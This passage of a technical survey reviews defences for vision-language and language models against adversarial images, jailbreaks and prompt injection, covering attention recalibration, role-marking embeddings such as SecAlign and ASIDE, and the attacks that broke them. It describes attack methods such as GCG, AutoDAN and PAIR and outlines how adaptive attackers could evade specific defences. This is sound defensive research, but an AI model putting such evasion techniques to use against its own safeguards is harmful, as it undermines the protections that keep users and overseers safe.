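The gain in clean accuracy is large, but the gain in robustness almost disappears under AutoAttack, a standard attack that should be no stronger than one designed for the defence. PGD and AutoAttack give nearly the same results for ordinary fine-tuning, but differ by 11 to 13 points for the attention methods. This suggests the attention terms make the gradient less useful to PGD without a matching gain in robustness. At 2/255, both attention methods do worse than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

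Yu and colleagues used different weights for the AutoAttack tests, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.009 for TGA-ZSR and from 0.10 to 0.07 for Comp-TGA, so the results in the AutoAttack column come from different models than those in the other columns. The change for Comp-TGA is small, though, and its score still fell by 13 points. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited and that their adaptive attacks may need refinement.

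The ablations test the hypothesis more directly. In the 2024 paper, training on attacked images alone gave 29.5% robust accuracy under PGD. Adding the α term, which restores the attention of attacked images, raised this to 31.7%, and then adding the β term, which involves no attacked images, raised it to 42.0%. For Comp-TGA, the α term added 1.2 points and the β term 13.8. The α term may help more once the β term is in place, but neither ablation tests the β term alone. On this evidence, most of the gain seems to come from keeping the encoder close to the original on clean images.

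In another test, Yu and colleagues replaced the text-guided maps with maps from Grad-CAM, a common method that uses gradients to find the image regions that influence a model's answer. The model then had 29.5% robust and 45.0% clean accuracy, almost the same as with no attention terms. If keeping attention on the right region were what mattered, another reasonable map of that region should have helped at least a little.

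Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models*, extended the idea to attacks on the text and on both inputs at once. Their method, AGH-MAT, adds a map in the other direction, B, which uses the image to weight the words. Training makes A′ resemble A and B′ resemble B, where the prime marks attacked inputs, and the original model again serves as a reference. To counter distortions within the image encoder, a second module combines attention from shallow layers, which carry geometric detail, with attention from deep layers, which carry meaning. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on 15 datasets, on both the training task and new tasks. Covering text attacks is a real extension, since TGA-ZSR assumes that the attacker changes only pixels. But the method combines adversarial training, a frozen reference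 and two kinds of alignment, so one cannot conclude from a better overall score that restored attention produced it.

### Subtracting the attention of function words

*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Function-word De-Attention (FDA), which changes the forward computation. The method is designed for models with a fusion encoder, which CLIP lacks. In this encoder, the words of a caption attend to the patches of an image, so the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image.

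Their idea is that words such as "the" and "of" carry little meaning, so an attacker can easily pull an image towards them. FDA encodes the caption a second time with every word hidden except the function words and a summary token. It computes the cross-attention scores S for this reduced caption and subtracts the result from the ordinary output:

Att_new = min(Att − G(softmax_image(S)V), Att − G(softmax_text(S)V))

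One softmax normalises the scores over the image patches, and the other normalises the same scores over the text tokens. G controls how much to subtract, and the minimum keeps the smaller result for each entry.

Suppose an image captioned "a picture of the dog" has three patches, showing the dog, some grass and a fence. All the weights in this example are invented, and G halves its input. The patches' values are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the output at the summary token equals that token's attention weights.

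1. With the full caption, the weights are 0.5 for the dog, 0.2 for the grass and 0.3 for the fence.
2. With only "a", "of" and "the" visible, the softmax over patches gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Subtracting half of each leaves 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0.
3. The softmax over text tokens gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Subtracting half of each leaves 0.45, 0.05 and 0.1.
4. The minimum of the two results is 0.4, 0.05 and 0.0, so the dog's share of the total has risen from 50% to 89%.

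Suppose an attack now makes the fence match the word "dog", which moves the full caption's weights to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6 but leaves the function words' weights unchanged. The first subtraction leaves 0.15, 0.05 and 0.3, and the second leaves 0.2, 0.0 and 0.4. The minimum is 0.15, 0.0 and 0.3, so the fence still has the highest weight. The subtraction can remove only what also appears in the function words' attention, and an attacker who knows this can avoid those words.

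Tian and colleagues tested FDA against such an attacker. They fine-tuned three models, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP, with FDA in the first fusion layers and half of the attention heads, without using attacked images. In every attack, the attacker had white-box access to the model, including FDA, and tried to make an image match a particular wrong caption. One of the three attacks, masked APGD, hides the function words while it computes the perturbation. The next table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks for text-to-image retrieval on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

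| Model | ε | No defence | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 2/255 | 65.9% | 58.7% |
| ALBEF | 4/255 | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| TCL | 2/255 | 70.6% | 68.5% |
| TCL | 4/255 | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| BLIP | 2/255 | 63.3% | 41.0% |
| BLIP | 4/255 | 86.4% | 60.6% |

Clean retrieval accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. For BLIP, the added robustness is worth this small loss, and it was measured with an attack run against the defended model. For the other two models, the gain is small or absent against the most effective attack. The paper's main figures, average reductions of 18%, 13% and 53% for the three models, look better because they average relative changes over all attacks, including weak ones, so a fall from 0.71% to 0.35% under plain PGD counts as a reduction of about half.

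FDA was also effective at visual grounding, where ALBEF must find the object that a phrase describes. On one test set at 2/255, it cut APGD's success rate from 11.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.8%. However, the targeted attack seldom worked there even without a defence.

Attacks that succeed with any wrong answer are harder to stop. Tian and colleagues tested FDA against these attacks only in combination with adversarial training. On BLIP, adding FDA to the adversarially trained TeCoA model lowered APGD's success rate from 41.2% to 38.2% at 2/255, and PGD's from 95.4% to 94.3% at 4/255.

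Some of the results fit poorly with the explanation about function words. On undefended ALBEF at 2/255, hiding these words from the attack raised its success rate from 14.7% to 65.9%, although they were supposed to make the model easier to attack. On BLIP, hiding them lowered the rate from 63.3% to 50.2%. Removing function words from the text during fine-tuning reduced attack success by only 1.6% in relative terms, compared with 23.1% for FDA. Subtracting the attention of adjectives, which carry meaning, still reduced it by 15.1%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from fine-tuning with some subtraction in the attention layer, regardless of which words are used.

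FDA's effect also depends on where the subtraction is applied, more than the paper suggests when it calls the method insensitive to position. On ALBEF, FDA reduced attack success by 18.5% when applied to half the heads in the first fusion layer, but by only 1.6% when applied to all heads in all layers. Applying it to the other half of the heads in every layer increased attack success by 8.7%.

### Attention as a guide at test time

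Hai, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*, use the model's attention, without changing it, to decide which parts of an image to protect. Their method, A-TPT, is a form of test-time prompt tuning, a family of methods whose random crops and distortions can destroy the small details that distinguish one kind of aircraft or bird from another.

An attack also corrupts the attention map that A-TPT would rely on. Hai and colleagues found that a standard way of tracing attention through the layers, which weights each attention value by its gradient, produces scattered peaks on attacked images. They compute one weight per token instead. With T for the token vectors entering a layer and S for the score of the target class,

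W = normalise(max(⟨T, ∇S⟩, 0))

The method multiplies the attention paid to each token by that token's weight and combines the last two layers into an attention map. It makes a mildly altered view b and a strongly distorted view v of the image, and blends them as (1 − λ)b + λv. The strength λ has two values, with the lower one used where attention is high, so that important regions stay closer to the mild view. After tuning the prompt on the most confident views, the model averages their predictions, giving more weight to views with smoother attention maps. Each view's weight is proportional to exp(−TV), where TV, the total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring patches in the map.

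For example, a map with rows (0.3, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2) has a total variation of 0.2, while one with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) has a total variation of 2.0. If these are the only two views, the smoother one gets 86% of the vote. But a smooth map can still be wrong, since a compact patch of attention on the wrong object also has low variation. Choosing the target class is also difficult, because the true class is unknown at test time and the model's own guess may be what the attacker wanted.

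Hai and colleagues report that A-TPT outperforms earlier test-time methods on clean and attacked images across nine datasets, most with closely related classes. Its evaluation has the same weakness as those of related methods, because attacks on plain CLIP are not designed to disturb the attention map or make a bad view look smooth. The design also assumes that useful attention survives the attack, which is nearly the opposite of the original hypothesis.

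### Robust models that ignore the picture at first

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (March 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of robustness in adversarially trained CLIP encoders, including FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues. They replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder one after another, from the input upwards, with parts from these robust encoders. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, replacing only the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from zero to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention step raised it to 80.7%, and later layers contributed little. On data unlike the training set, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

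The patch layer had become more sensitive to low spatial frequencies, such as broad shapes, and less sensitive to fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies. The first attention step had almost stopped responding to the image. Its outputs for two random pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.985 in FARE, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. Ordinary CLIP's attention followed the outlines of objects, while FARE's focused on blank, bright areas of background. Nie and colleagues estimated each attention head's contribution to robustness and found that the heads focused on white regions contributed most.

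They built a defence, R-Adapt, that imitates both changes in a frozen CLIP encoder. It first blurs the image by multiplying each spatial frequency D by exp(−D²/2D₀²). With D₀ = 40, a pattern that repeats 40 times across the picture keeps 61% of its strength, and one that repeats 80 times keeps 14%. It then replaces the output h of the first attention step with

α · a + β · h

where a is a fixed anchor, for instance the output that a robust model gives for a plain white image. With a robust model's anchor, α is 1.2 and β is 0, so the first attention step gives the same output for every picture. The image still gets through because each layer adds its attention output to the existing token vectors instead of replacing them. A trained version, R-Adapt⁺, fits the anchor to 2,000 attacked images and uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

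Averaged over 16 datasets, R-Adapt⁺ had 67.0% clean accuracy and 57.2% under AutoAttack's main gradient attack at 4/255. FARE had 56.2% and 52.8%, and TGA-ZSR, retrained on ImageNet, had 56.3% and 50.2%. In LLaVA, an anchor trained at 16/255 raised the share of attacked images whose captions named the right object from 21.3% to 85.3%.

These robustness figures are hard to accept as white-box results. TeCoA scored 49.6% on clean images and 48.4% under PGD at 4/255, whereas the TeCoA encoder that Li and colleagues tested lost more than two thirds of its accuracy at the same budget. The blur alone gave 57.5% on Caltech256, but a blur is a fixed linear operation, and an attacker who includes it in the gradient can put the perturbation into the frequencies that the blur lets through. The perturbations seem to have been computed on ordinary CLIP and then reused on the other models.

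If so, the result of the replacement experiment may have occurred because a perturbation fitted to CLIP's first layers stops working when those layers are replaced, wherever the donor model's robustness lies. The experiment locates robustness in the shallow layers only if the attack was rerun from scratch on each hybrid.

The measurements of attention on unattacked images do not depend on this. They show that adversarial training made early attention in these encoders independent of the image, rather than keeping it on the object. R-Adapt replaces the output of that step with a constant and still reaches about 65% clean accuracy, compared with 69.8% for ordinary CLIP, so the model can largely do without early attention to the object. This suggests that the shifts in Yu and colleagues' maps, which come from the end of the encoder, are a by-product of features that went wrong earlier. Attention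 in the first layer could still play a causal role, perhaps by spreading the attack from one patch to others, but the remedy there would be to make attention less responsive rather than to redirect it to the object.

Fusion encoders may behave differently, because their attention determines which parts of the image each word draws on. FDA's gain on BLIP, under attacks that went through the defence, is the best evidence here that changing attention can help. It does not show that misdirected attention caused the errors, because fine-tuning with FDA also changed the model's other weights.

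## Recalibrating attention in language models against jailbreaks

Attention also shifts in language models under attack. A jailbreak usually surrounds a harmful request with other text, such as a fictional scene or a string of odd tokens, and several research groups have found that the model attends less to the request when the attack works. Some of these groups try to restore that attention, expecting the model to refuse as it does when given the request alone.

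### How attention slips

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention just before the model produces the first token of its answer. For each attention head, they added up the softmax weights from the last input token to the tokens of the harmful request. They divided the sum with the attack text by the sum without it and called the result the attention rate. If a head gives the request 40% of its attention without the attack text and 10% with it, the rate is 0.25.

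The gradient attack GCG was run for 2,000 steps on 100 harmful requests against four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Gemma 2, the median rate over all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 at the end. Softmax weights add up to one, so any added text takes some attention away from the request. But the suffix stayed at 60 tokens throughout, so the further drop came from the attack's choice of tokens.

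Hu and colleagues found the same pattern for AutoDAN, which evolves a prompt template, and for many-shot jailbreaking, which puts invented dialogues with compliant answers before the request. They took finished jailbreaks of both kinds and replaced a random share of the attack text with the letter x. The less they replaced, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate was.

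Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Feint and Attack*, compared five jailbreak methods on two Llama 2 models. The most successful method worked 76% of the time, with an average attention weight of about 0.005 on sensitive words, while the least successful worked 14% of the time, with a weight of about 0.009. Prompt length may explain part of the difference in weight, since elaborate jailbreaks tend to be longer and spread attention over more tokens.

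These are all correlations. As with images, the loss of attention could be a by-product of whatever makes the model comply.

### Sharpening

Hu and colleagues' defence, attention sharpening, divides the attention scores by a temperature T below 1. With sᵢ for the usual score of prompt token i, its new weight is

A · exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the prompt and A is the total attention that the head gave to the prompt before the change. Attention to the part of the answer already written stays the same.

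Suppose a head gives all its attention to a three-token prompt, with one token each for the harmful request, the attack text and some filler. The scores are invented.

| Scores (request, attack, filler) | T | Request | Attack text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |

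Halving T squares the ratio between any two weights, so the larger weight becomes even larger relative to the smaller one. In the last two rows, the attack text already outweighs the request, and sharpening halves the request's weight.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge this case and argue that the attack fails there too, because a model that barely attends to the request cannot give a harmful answer on its topic. They may be right, but if the defence can work whether attention to the request rises or falls, its success is not evidence that restoring attention stops jailbreaks.

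The test of sharpening used jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defence was 100% by construction. Sharpening lowered it to 51% on average, ranging from 28% on Gemma 2 to 75% on Mistral. The models sample their answers, so some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second try even without sharpening. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older model, the average win rate fell from 83.2% to 80.7%.

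Token Highlighter, an earlier defence by the same researchers, shrinks the embeddings of the most influential tokens. It did slightly better than sharpening on both attack success (48%) and win rate (82.9%), but it has to compute a gradient for every prompt, while sharpening adds almost no computation. SmoothLLM, which combines the answers to 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt, lowered attack success to 29% and the win rate to 66.1%.

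### Moving attention back to the request

Sharpening does not identify which tokens contain the request. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) adds a step to locate them and changes attention only in selected heads.

1. Before deployment, the developer collects jailbreaks that the model resisted and jailbreaks that succeeded. For each head and prompt, the developer computes S = (r − a)/r, where r is the average attention to a token of the request and a the average attention to a token of the attack text.
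2. The developer selects the heads whose average S is higher in the resisted cases by more than a threshold, 0.1 for Llama 2 and 0.03 for Vicuna.
3. When a message arrives, a separate prompt asks a language model for the user's hidden intention, which identifies the tokens to emphasise.
4. In the selected heads, DETAM raises the weights of those tokens by a factor of 5 and rescales all weights to add up to one. It does this only for the first five tokens of the answer, because refusals usually begin there.

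For example, a head might give each request token 0.04 and each attack token 0.02 when the model resists, so S is 0.5. If the figures are 0.02 and 0.03 when the attack succeeds, S is −0.5. The difference of 1.0 is well above either threshold.

The printed formula for the last step multiplies the attention mask. Taken literally, this would change nothing, because the mask is normally zero for every visible token. The accompanying text instead describes multiplying the weights. On that reading, DETAM would change the slipped weights in the table from 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090 to 0.618, 0.336 and 0.045. The request would again have the largest weight, which sharpening could not achieve.

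Li and colleagues tested five kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. The average success rate fell from 46.0% to 1.2% on Llama 2 7B and from 81.8% to 4.0% on Vicuna 13B. On 200 prompts modelled on jailbreaks from real conversations, the rate on Vicuna fell less, from 76.5% to 26.5%.

DETAM has substantial drawbacks. It raised Llama 2's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 32.0% to 66.4%. Two rival defences were worse, at about 78%. On a harder set of the same kind, DETAM lowered false refusals from 92.3% to 85.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the increase on XSTest. The share of prompts on which the model followed every formatting instruction fell from 29.4% to 26.6%. Finding the intention with a separate prompt also doubles the running time, though a small dedicated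 model could do this with less computation.

DETAM with heads selected on Llama 2 cut the success rate of one attack on Llama 3 8B from 96% to 4%, while DETAM with random heads cut it to 22%. Most of the protection therefore came from emphasising the request at all, and selecting the heads added a smaller gain. This result supports the slipping hypothesis better than sharpening does, because DETAM does raise attention to the request. However, false refusals also rose, which suggests that the emphasis makes the model refuse more in general. The result therefore does not show that the model recognises harm any better.

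### Scaling whole heads

*AttentionSwitch*, published in November 2026, does not need to find the request. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave each head's distribution of attention as it is and multiply the head's output by

α = exp(λ · g(q·w/√d + b))

where q is the head's normalised query at that position, w and b are learned, g is a nonlinear function, and λ sets the strength. A value of α above 1 amplifies the head and a value below 1 weakens it. Training chooses 20% of the heads and learns their scaling at the same time, with the rest of the model frozen. The scaling applies only while the model reads the prompt, and it affects the answer through the keys and values stored for the prompt's tokens.

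Training on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples took about a minute. Across five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, the average share of attacks rejected rose from 71.2% to 96.6%, although six of the nine attack types were absent from training. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not change. The share of ordinary requests answered fell from 99.1% to 97.7%, and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose from 8.6% to 10.1%. These side effects are far smaller than DETAM's, though the two studies used different models and tests.

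When Obidov and colleagues replaced the query-dependent factor with a fixed one for each head, the rejection rate dropped to 82.9%. Choosing the heads before learning the scaling gave a rate of 92.7%. Most of the gain over simpler versions thus comes from adjusting the scaling to the input. The method has no rule about where attention should go, so its results neither support nor contradict the idea that jailbreaks succeed by drawing attention away from the request.

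### Limiting outlying tokens

The robust attention of *ProTransformer*, introduced earlier, corrects for unusual values rather than misplaced attention. Hou and colleagues compute the output z that minimises

Σⱼ aⱼ · ρ(‖vⱼ − z‖)

where aⱼ is the ordinary attention weight of token j, vⱼ its value and ρ a penalty on distance. For large language models, Hou and colleagues prefer the Huber penalty, which squares distances up to a threshold δ, as ordinary attention does, and grows only linearly beyond it. The layer then multiplies each weight by min(1, δ/‖vⱼ − z‖), instead of the factor with the cut-off γ given earlier, and rescales the weights. With δ = 0.3, a token whose value is 0.2 away from z keeps its full weight, and one that is 3 away keeps a tenth. The cut-off version worked best on small models but cost LLaMA too much accuracy on unattacked text.

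GCG suffixes prepared on ordinary Vicuna 7B succeeded 91.8% of the time. Robust attention lowered this to 70.0% at δ = 1, 21.8% at δ = 0.3 and 1.8% at δ = 0.1.

The last figure needs some caution. Once δ is smaller than every distance, it cancels out when the weights are rescaled, so the method divides each token's weight by its distance from z. That is another penalty that Hou and colleagues found too damaging for LLaMA. Their jailbreak experiments measured only attack success, by looking for refusal phrases, so they do not show whether Vicuna still answers ordinary questions at δ = 0.1.

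### Reading attention as an alarm

Pu and colleagues describe their defence as calibrating attention, but it uses the attention weights to decide when to add a written instruction and does not alter them directly, so it is not an architectural defence. It computes the entropy of the weights, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens, and adds a related measure of how each token attends to the others. If the total exceeds a threshold, the defence puts a warning in front of the message and asks the model to look for harmful parts first.

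On Llama 2 13B, Pu and colleagues' attention-based defence cut the average success rate of nine attacks from 45.0% to 1.8%. A defence that only reminds the model to behave safely, without measuring attention, cut it to 3.2%. Measuring attention might still be useful if it avoided adding the warning to ordinary requests, but Pu and colleagues tested their defence only on attacks.

Rennervate uses attention to detect prompt injection. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) train a detector that combines signals from many attention heads and from the response tokens. It marks the individual tokens that belong to a planted instruction, so the application can remove them and keep the rest of the document. They report that it outperformed 15 other defences on five models and six datasets, and that it withstood adaptive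 attackers.

### Attacks on the defended model

For three of the defences that change attention or head outputs, the developers also ran attacks directly on the defended model. The table gives attack success without and with each defence. For *AttentionSwitch*, every attack that the model did not reject counts as a success.

| Defence | Static attacks | Attacks run on the defended model |
|---|---|---|
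| Sharpening, four models | 100% → 51% | 42% → 34% (T = 0.4) or 23% (T = 0.2) |
| ProTransformer, Vicuna 7B, δ = 0.3 | 91.8% → 21.8% | 87.4% → 78.6% |
| AttentionSwitch, five models | 28.8% → 3.4% | 40.8% → 14.8% |
| DETAM, Vicuna 13B | 81.8% → 4.0% | not tested |

ProTransformer loses most of its apparent protection when an attacker optimises new GCG suffixes directly against it. GCG suffixes are fragile, and randomly swapping 5% of the characters in the prompt also cut the transferred attack's success on ordinary Vicuna to 0.9%. Robust attention seems to have disrupted the transferred suffixes in much the same way. Hou and colleagues did not run the direct attack at δ = 0.1, the setting with the best result against transferred suffixes.

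Sharpening did better against GCG, especially on Qwen 2.5, where GCG's success rate fell from 63% at T = 1 to 11% at T = 0.2. But a temperature of 0.2 multiplies every score by five, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient. GCG may therefore have failed to find jailbreaks that still existed. An attacker could compute the gradients at T = 1 and try the resulting candidates on the sharpened model, or use a search that needs no gradients, like the one that broke most of the twelve defences discussed earlier. Hu and colleagues tested only GCG. Their formula also gives the attacker an obvious target, because the defence adds weight to attack text that outscores the request in enough heads.

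Obidov and colleagues tested the defence with GCG and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after seeing each response. PAIR's success rate fell from 52.8% to 7.7% on Vicuna 13B, but only from 28.5% to 21.7% on Llama 3.1, a drop not much larger than the sampling error. GCG and PAIR are standard attacks aimed at the defended model, and neither is designed to exploit the scaling rule. An attacker with the weights could add a term to GCG's objective that pushes the scaling factors back towards 1.

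The evidence for DETAM covers only static attacks. Its weak point is probably the step that identifies the user's intention. If a message makes that step mistake a harmless cover story for the intention, DETAM will multiply the attention to the cover story by five. Gates that depend on a token's source do not need to infer intention, but they cannot help when the request and the attack text both come from the user.

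Pu and colleagues' alarm has also been tested only against static attacks. The strongest of these was their own, which succeeded 94.3% of the time on Llama 2 13B without the defence and 4.3% with it. That attack uses prompts chosen to spread attention as widely as possible, and the alarm measures that spread. An attacker who knew about the alarm would instead look for jailbreaks that keep the entropy below the threshold.

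## Marking the source of each token in its representation

Defences against jailbreaks have to infer which words carry the harmful request, but with prompt injection the application often knows which text came from outside. It can mark that text for the model by placing delimiter tokens around it or by changing the vector of every token in it.

### Delimiters that the model learns to respect

StruQ adds the delimiter tokens described earlier to a pretrained model that does not yet follow instructions. It then trains the model on requests with and without an instruction planted in the data, teaching it to ignore the planted instruction. In use, a filter deletes the delimiters from incoming text, so an attacker can't end the data block by typing one.

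SecAlign keeps the delimiters and the filter but starts with a model that already follows instructions, and trains it on pairs of answers. For a prompt x that contains a planted instruction, the preferred answer a does the user's task and the rejected answer b does the attacker's. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β · [log(p(a|x)/p₀(a|x)) − log(p(b|x)/p₀(b|x))])

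where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the original model, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of a by 5 and lowers that of b by 15, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.13. StruQ's training only rewards the right answer, while SecAlign's also penalises the wrong one.

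Meta SecAlign applies a refined version of this method to Llama 3.3 70B. It freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a set of small added matrices with 349 million parameters in total. Tool outputs go into a separate input role that marks them as data. An adaptive search attack still succeeded against it in 96% of cases on AgentDojo.

This training can make a model worse at handling prompts that include solved examples. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, gave Meta SecAlign school mathematics problems, each preceded by one solved example, with everything marked as trusted. Meta SecAlign scored 2.0%, compared with 93.7% for the original Llama. Without the example, Meta SecAlign scored 92.2%. On the exam questions of MMLU, it scored 28.4% with five examples in the same message and 81.7% when each example had its own turn in the conversation. The model often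 answered one of the examples instead of the final question. It may have learned to obey whichever instruction comes first, because this kind of training puts the planted instruction in the data, after the user's request.

### How the delimiters failed

Hand-written injections almost never succeeded against StruQ or SecAlign in their developers' tests. The gradient attack GCG also scored close to zero against SecAlign. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) argues that GCG scored so low because it is a poor test of these models. Its gradients gave so little guidance that a search without them progressed almost as fast.

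Pandya and colleagues' own attack searches for inputs that make the model attend to the planted instruction and neglect everything else. With white-box access and up to 25 optimised tokens, it succeeded 75% of the time against a Mistral model with SecAlign and 57% against a Llama 3 model. Larger budgets raised the rate to as much as 80%. These results are consistent with the attention formula, which does not limit the weight that a token inside the data block can receive. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the entire prompt, which Pandya and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

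*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that the original tests of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on one planted instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. A model can learn to resist that instruction without learning to separate instructions from data.

They tested both defences on Llama 3 8B with many planted tasks. The table gives the average score on the attacker's task, where 1 means the model always completed it. "Language tasks" are seven ordinary jobs such as spam detection and summarising. The adapted GCG attack imitates the filtered delimiters using ordinary tokens with similar embeddings.

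| Defence | Planted tasks | Hand-written attack | GCG | Adapted GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Language tasks | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | Language tasks | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | Language tasks | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| None | Exam questions | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | Exam questions | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | Exam questions | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The defences did better against hand-written attacks than Jia and colleagues suggest, because part of the 0.10 and 0.14 scores is probably due to chance. The defended models answered only about 35% of the exam questions correctly even without an attack, and a wrong answer to the user's multiple-choice question can happen to match the attacker's answer. The GCG scores are far too high to be due to chance, though they come from only 50 language cases and 25 exam cases.

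Both defences also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. SecAlign lowered the average score on the language tasks from 0.65 to 0.48, and StruQ lowered it to 0.54. When a judge compared the defended models' answers with those of the model they were tuned from, StruQ won 21.6% of the comparisons and SecAlign won 36.4%. The original evaluations found no loss because they compared the defended and undefended models with a much older model, which both beat easily.

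### Three ways to build in the role label

In a long document, a delimiter may be thousands of tokens away from the words whose role it marks. The alternative is to put the role label into each token's own vector. In the formulas below, e(x) is the ordinary embedding of token x and r is its role.

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), adds a learned vector for each role:

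e(x) + s_r

The method uses vectors to mark each token with one of four roles: system prompt, user message, data or the model's own output. The idea comes from BERT, an earlier language model that used such vectors to distinguish two input sentences.

ASIDE replaces the embedding of a data token with R·e(x), where R is the rotation described earlier. For an angle θ, it changes each pair of coordinates as follows:

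(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ, x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ)

ASIDE rotates a data token's embedding by 90 degrees, so the two-dimensional embedding (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). ISE adds a learned role vector instead. If that vector were (0.3, −0.2) for data, the same embedding would become (2.3, 0.8), which points in almost the same direction as the original (their cosine is 0.99), though training can make the role vector larger.

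The rotation has no parameters to learn. Zverev and colleagues rejected the more obvious option, a second embedding table for data, because it would double the size of the embedding layer and need a lot of training text with labelled roles. Their method depends on how the embeddings are spread out. If they filled the space evenly in all directions, rotating them would give the same cloud of points, and a vector would carry little information about its source. Earlier research suggests that embeddings occupy only part of the space, which leaves room for the rotated copies.

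Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR) repeats the label at every layer. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a mark added only at the input loses its effect as the vectors pass through the model. With hᵢⱼ for the vector of token i entering layer j, AIR uses

hᵢⱼ + s_{j,r}

Each layer has its own learned vector for each role, and one more set follows the last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and three roles, this adds 33 × 3 × 4,096 parameters, about 0.005% of the model's total.

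Wu and colleagues first tested ISE on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained without attack examples. The share of hand-written injections it resisted rose from 50.6% with delimiters to 66.4% with ISE. Against the hardest injection, which fakes an answer to the user's request and then makes a new request, resistance rose from 7.2% to 40.4%. After training on attack examples, both versions resisted at least 99% of similar attacks. When the attacker put text at both the start and end of the data instead of only at the end, the delimiter model resisted 82.9% and the ISE model 90.3%. They acknowledge that ISE offers only limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

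### Measuring separation

The separation score measures the property that these methods are meant to provide. Each of its 9,160 test cases has an instruction, some data and a probe, which is an unrelated small request with an easily recognised answer. The tester runs the model once with the probe in the instruction, where the model should carry it out, and once with the probe in the data, where it shouldn't. The score is

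S = (cases where the model obeys the probe in the instruction but not in the data) / (cases where it obeys the probe in the instruction)

Suppose a model obeys 60 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and obeys 20 of those 60 when they are in the data. Its score is 40/60, or 67%. A companion measure, utility, is the share of probes it obeys in the instruction, here 60%.

The probes are harmless and nobody optimises them, so a high score does not show that the model would withstand an attacker. It also does not show that the model can use the data, because a model that ignored everything marked as data would score 100%.

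### What the rotation achieved

Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples. None of the examples contained an attack, so any gain comes from the architecture and not from having seen similar attacks. For each model, they compared the rotation with ISE and with delimiters plus a written explanation of which part was data.

ASIDE's separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than the delimiter models', while ISE brought no consistent gain over delimiters. ASIDE's largest gain, on Mistral 7B, came with a fall in utility from 45.0% to 25.3%, so the model had become less likely to follow such requests wherever they appeared. Zverev and colleagues consider this fall an artefact of a brittle measure, since Mistral's answers to general instructions did not get worse.

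The attack tests used fixed injections. On BIPIA-text, which hides instructions in emails, web pages and tables, ASIDE cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%. On the benchmark from the StruQ paper, the injected instruction is to give one fixed word. ASIDE cut the average success rate from 45.6% to 28.1% when the injection came at the end of the data, and from 45% to 36% in the harder "out-of-distribution" version, which has injected text at both ends.

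| Model | Utility, delimiters → ASIDE | BIPIA-text attack success | StruQ out-of-distribution attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.8% → 39.1% | 19.0% → 4.8% | 45.3% → 50.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.3% → 61.9% | 15.8% → 3.0% | 54.6% → 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 63.0% | 13.6% → 4.1% | 50.5% → 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% → 72.6% | 18.3% → 14.5% | 50.2% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.9% → 66.3% | 10.2% → 2.8% | 45.3% → 7.6% |
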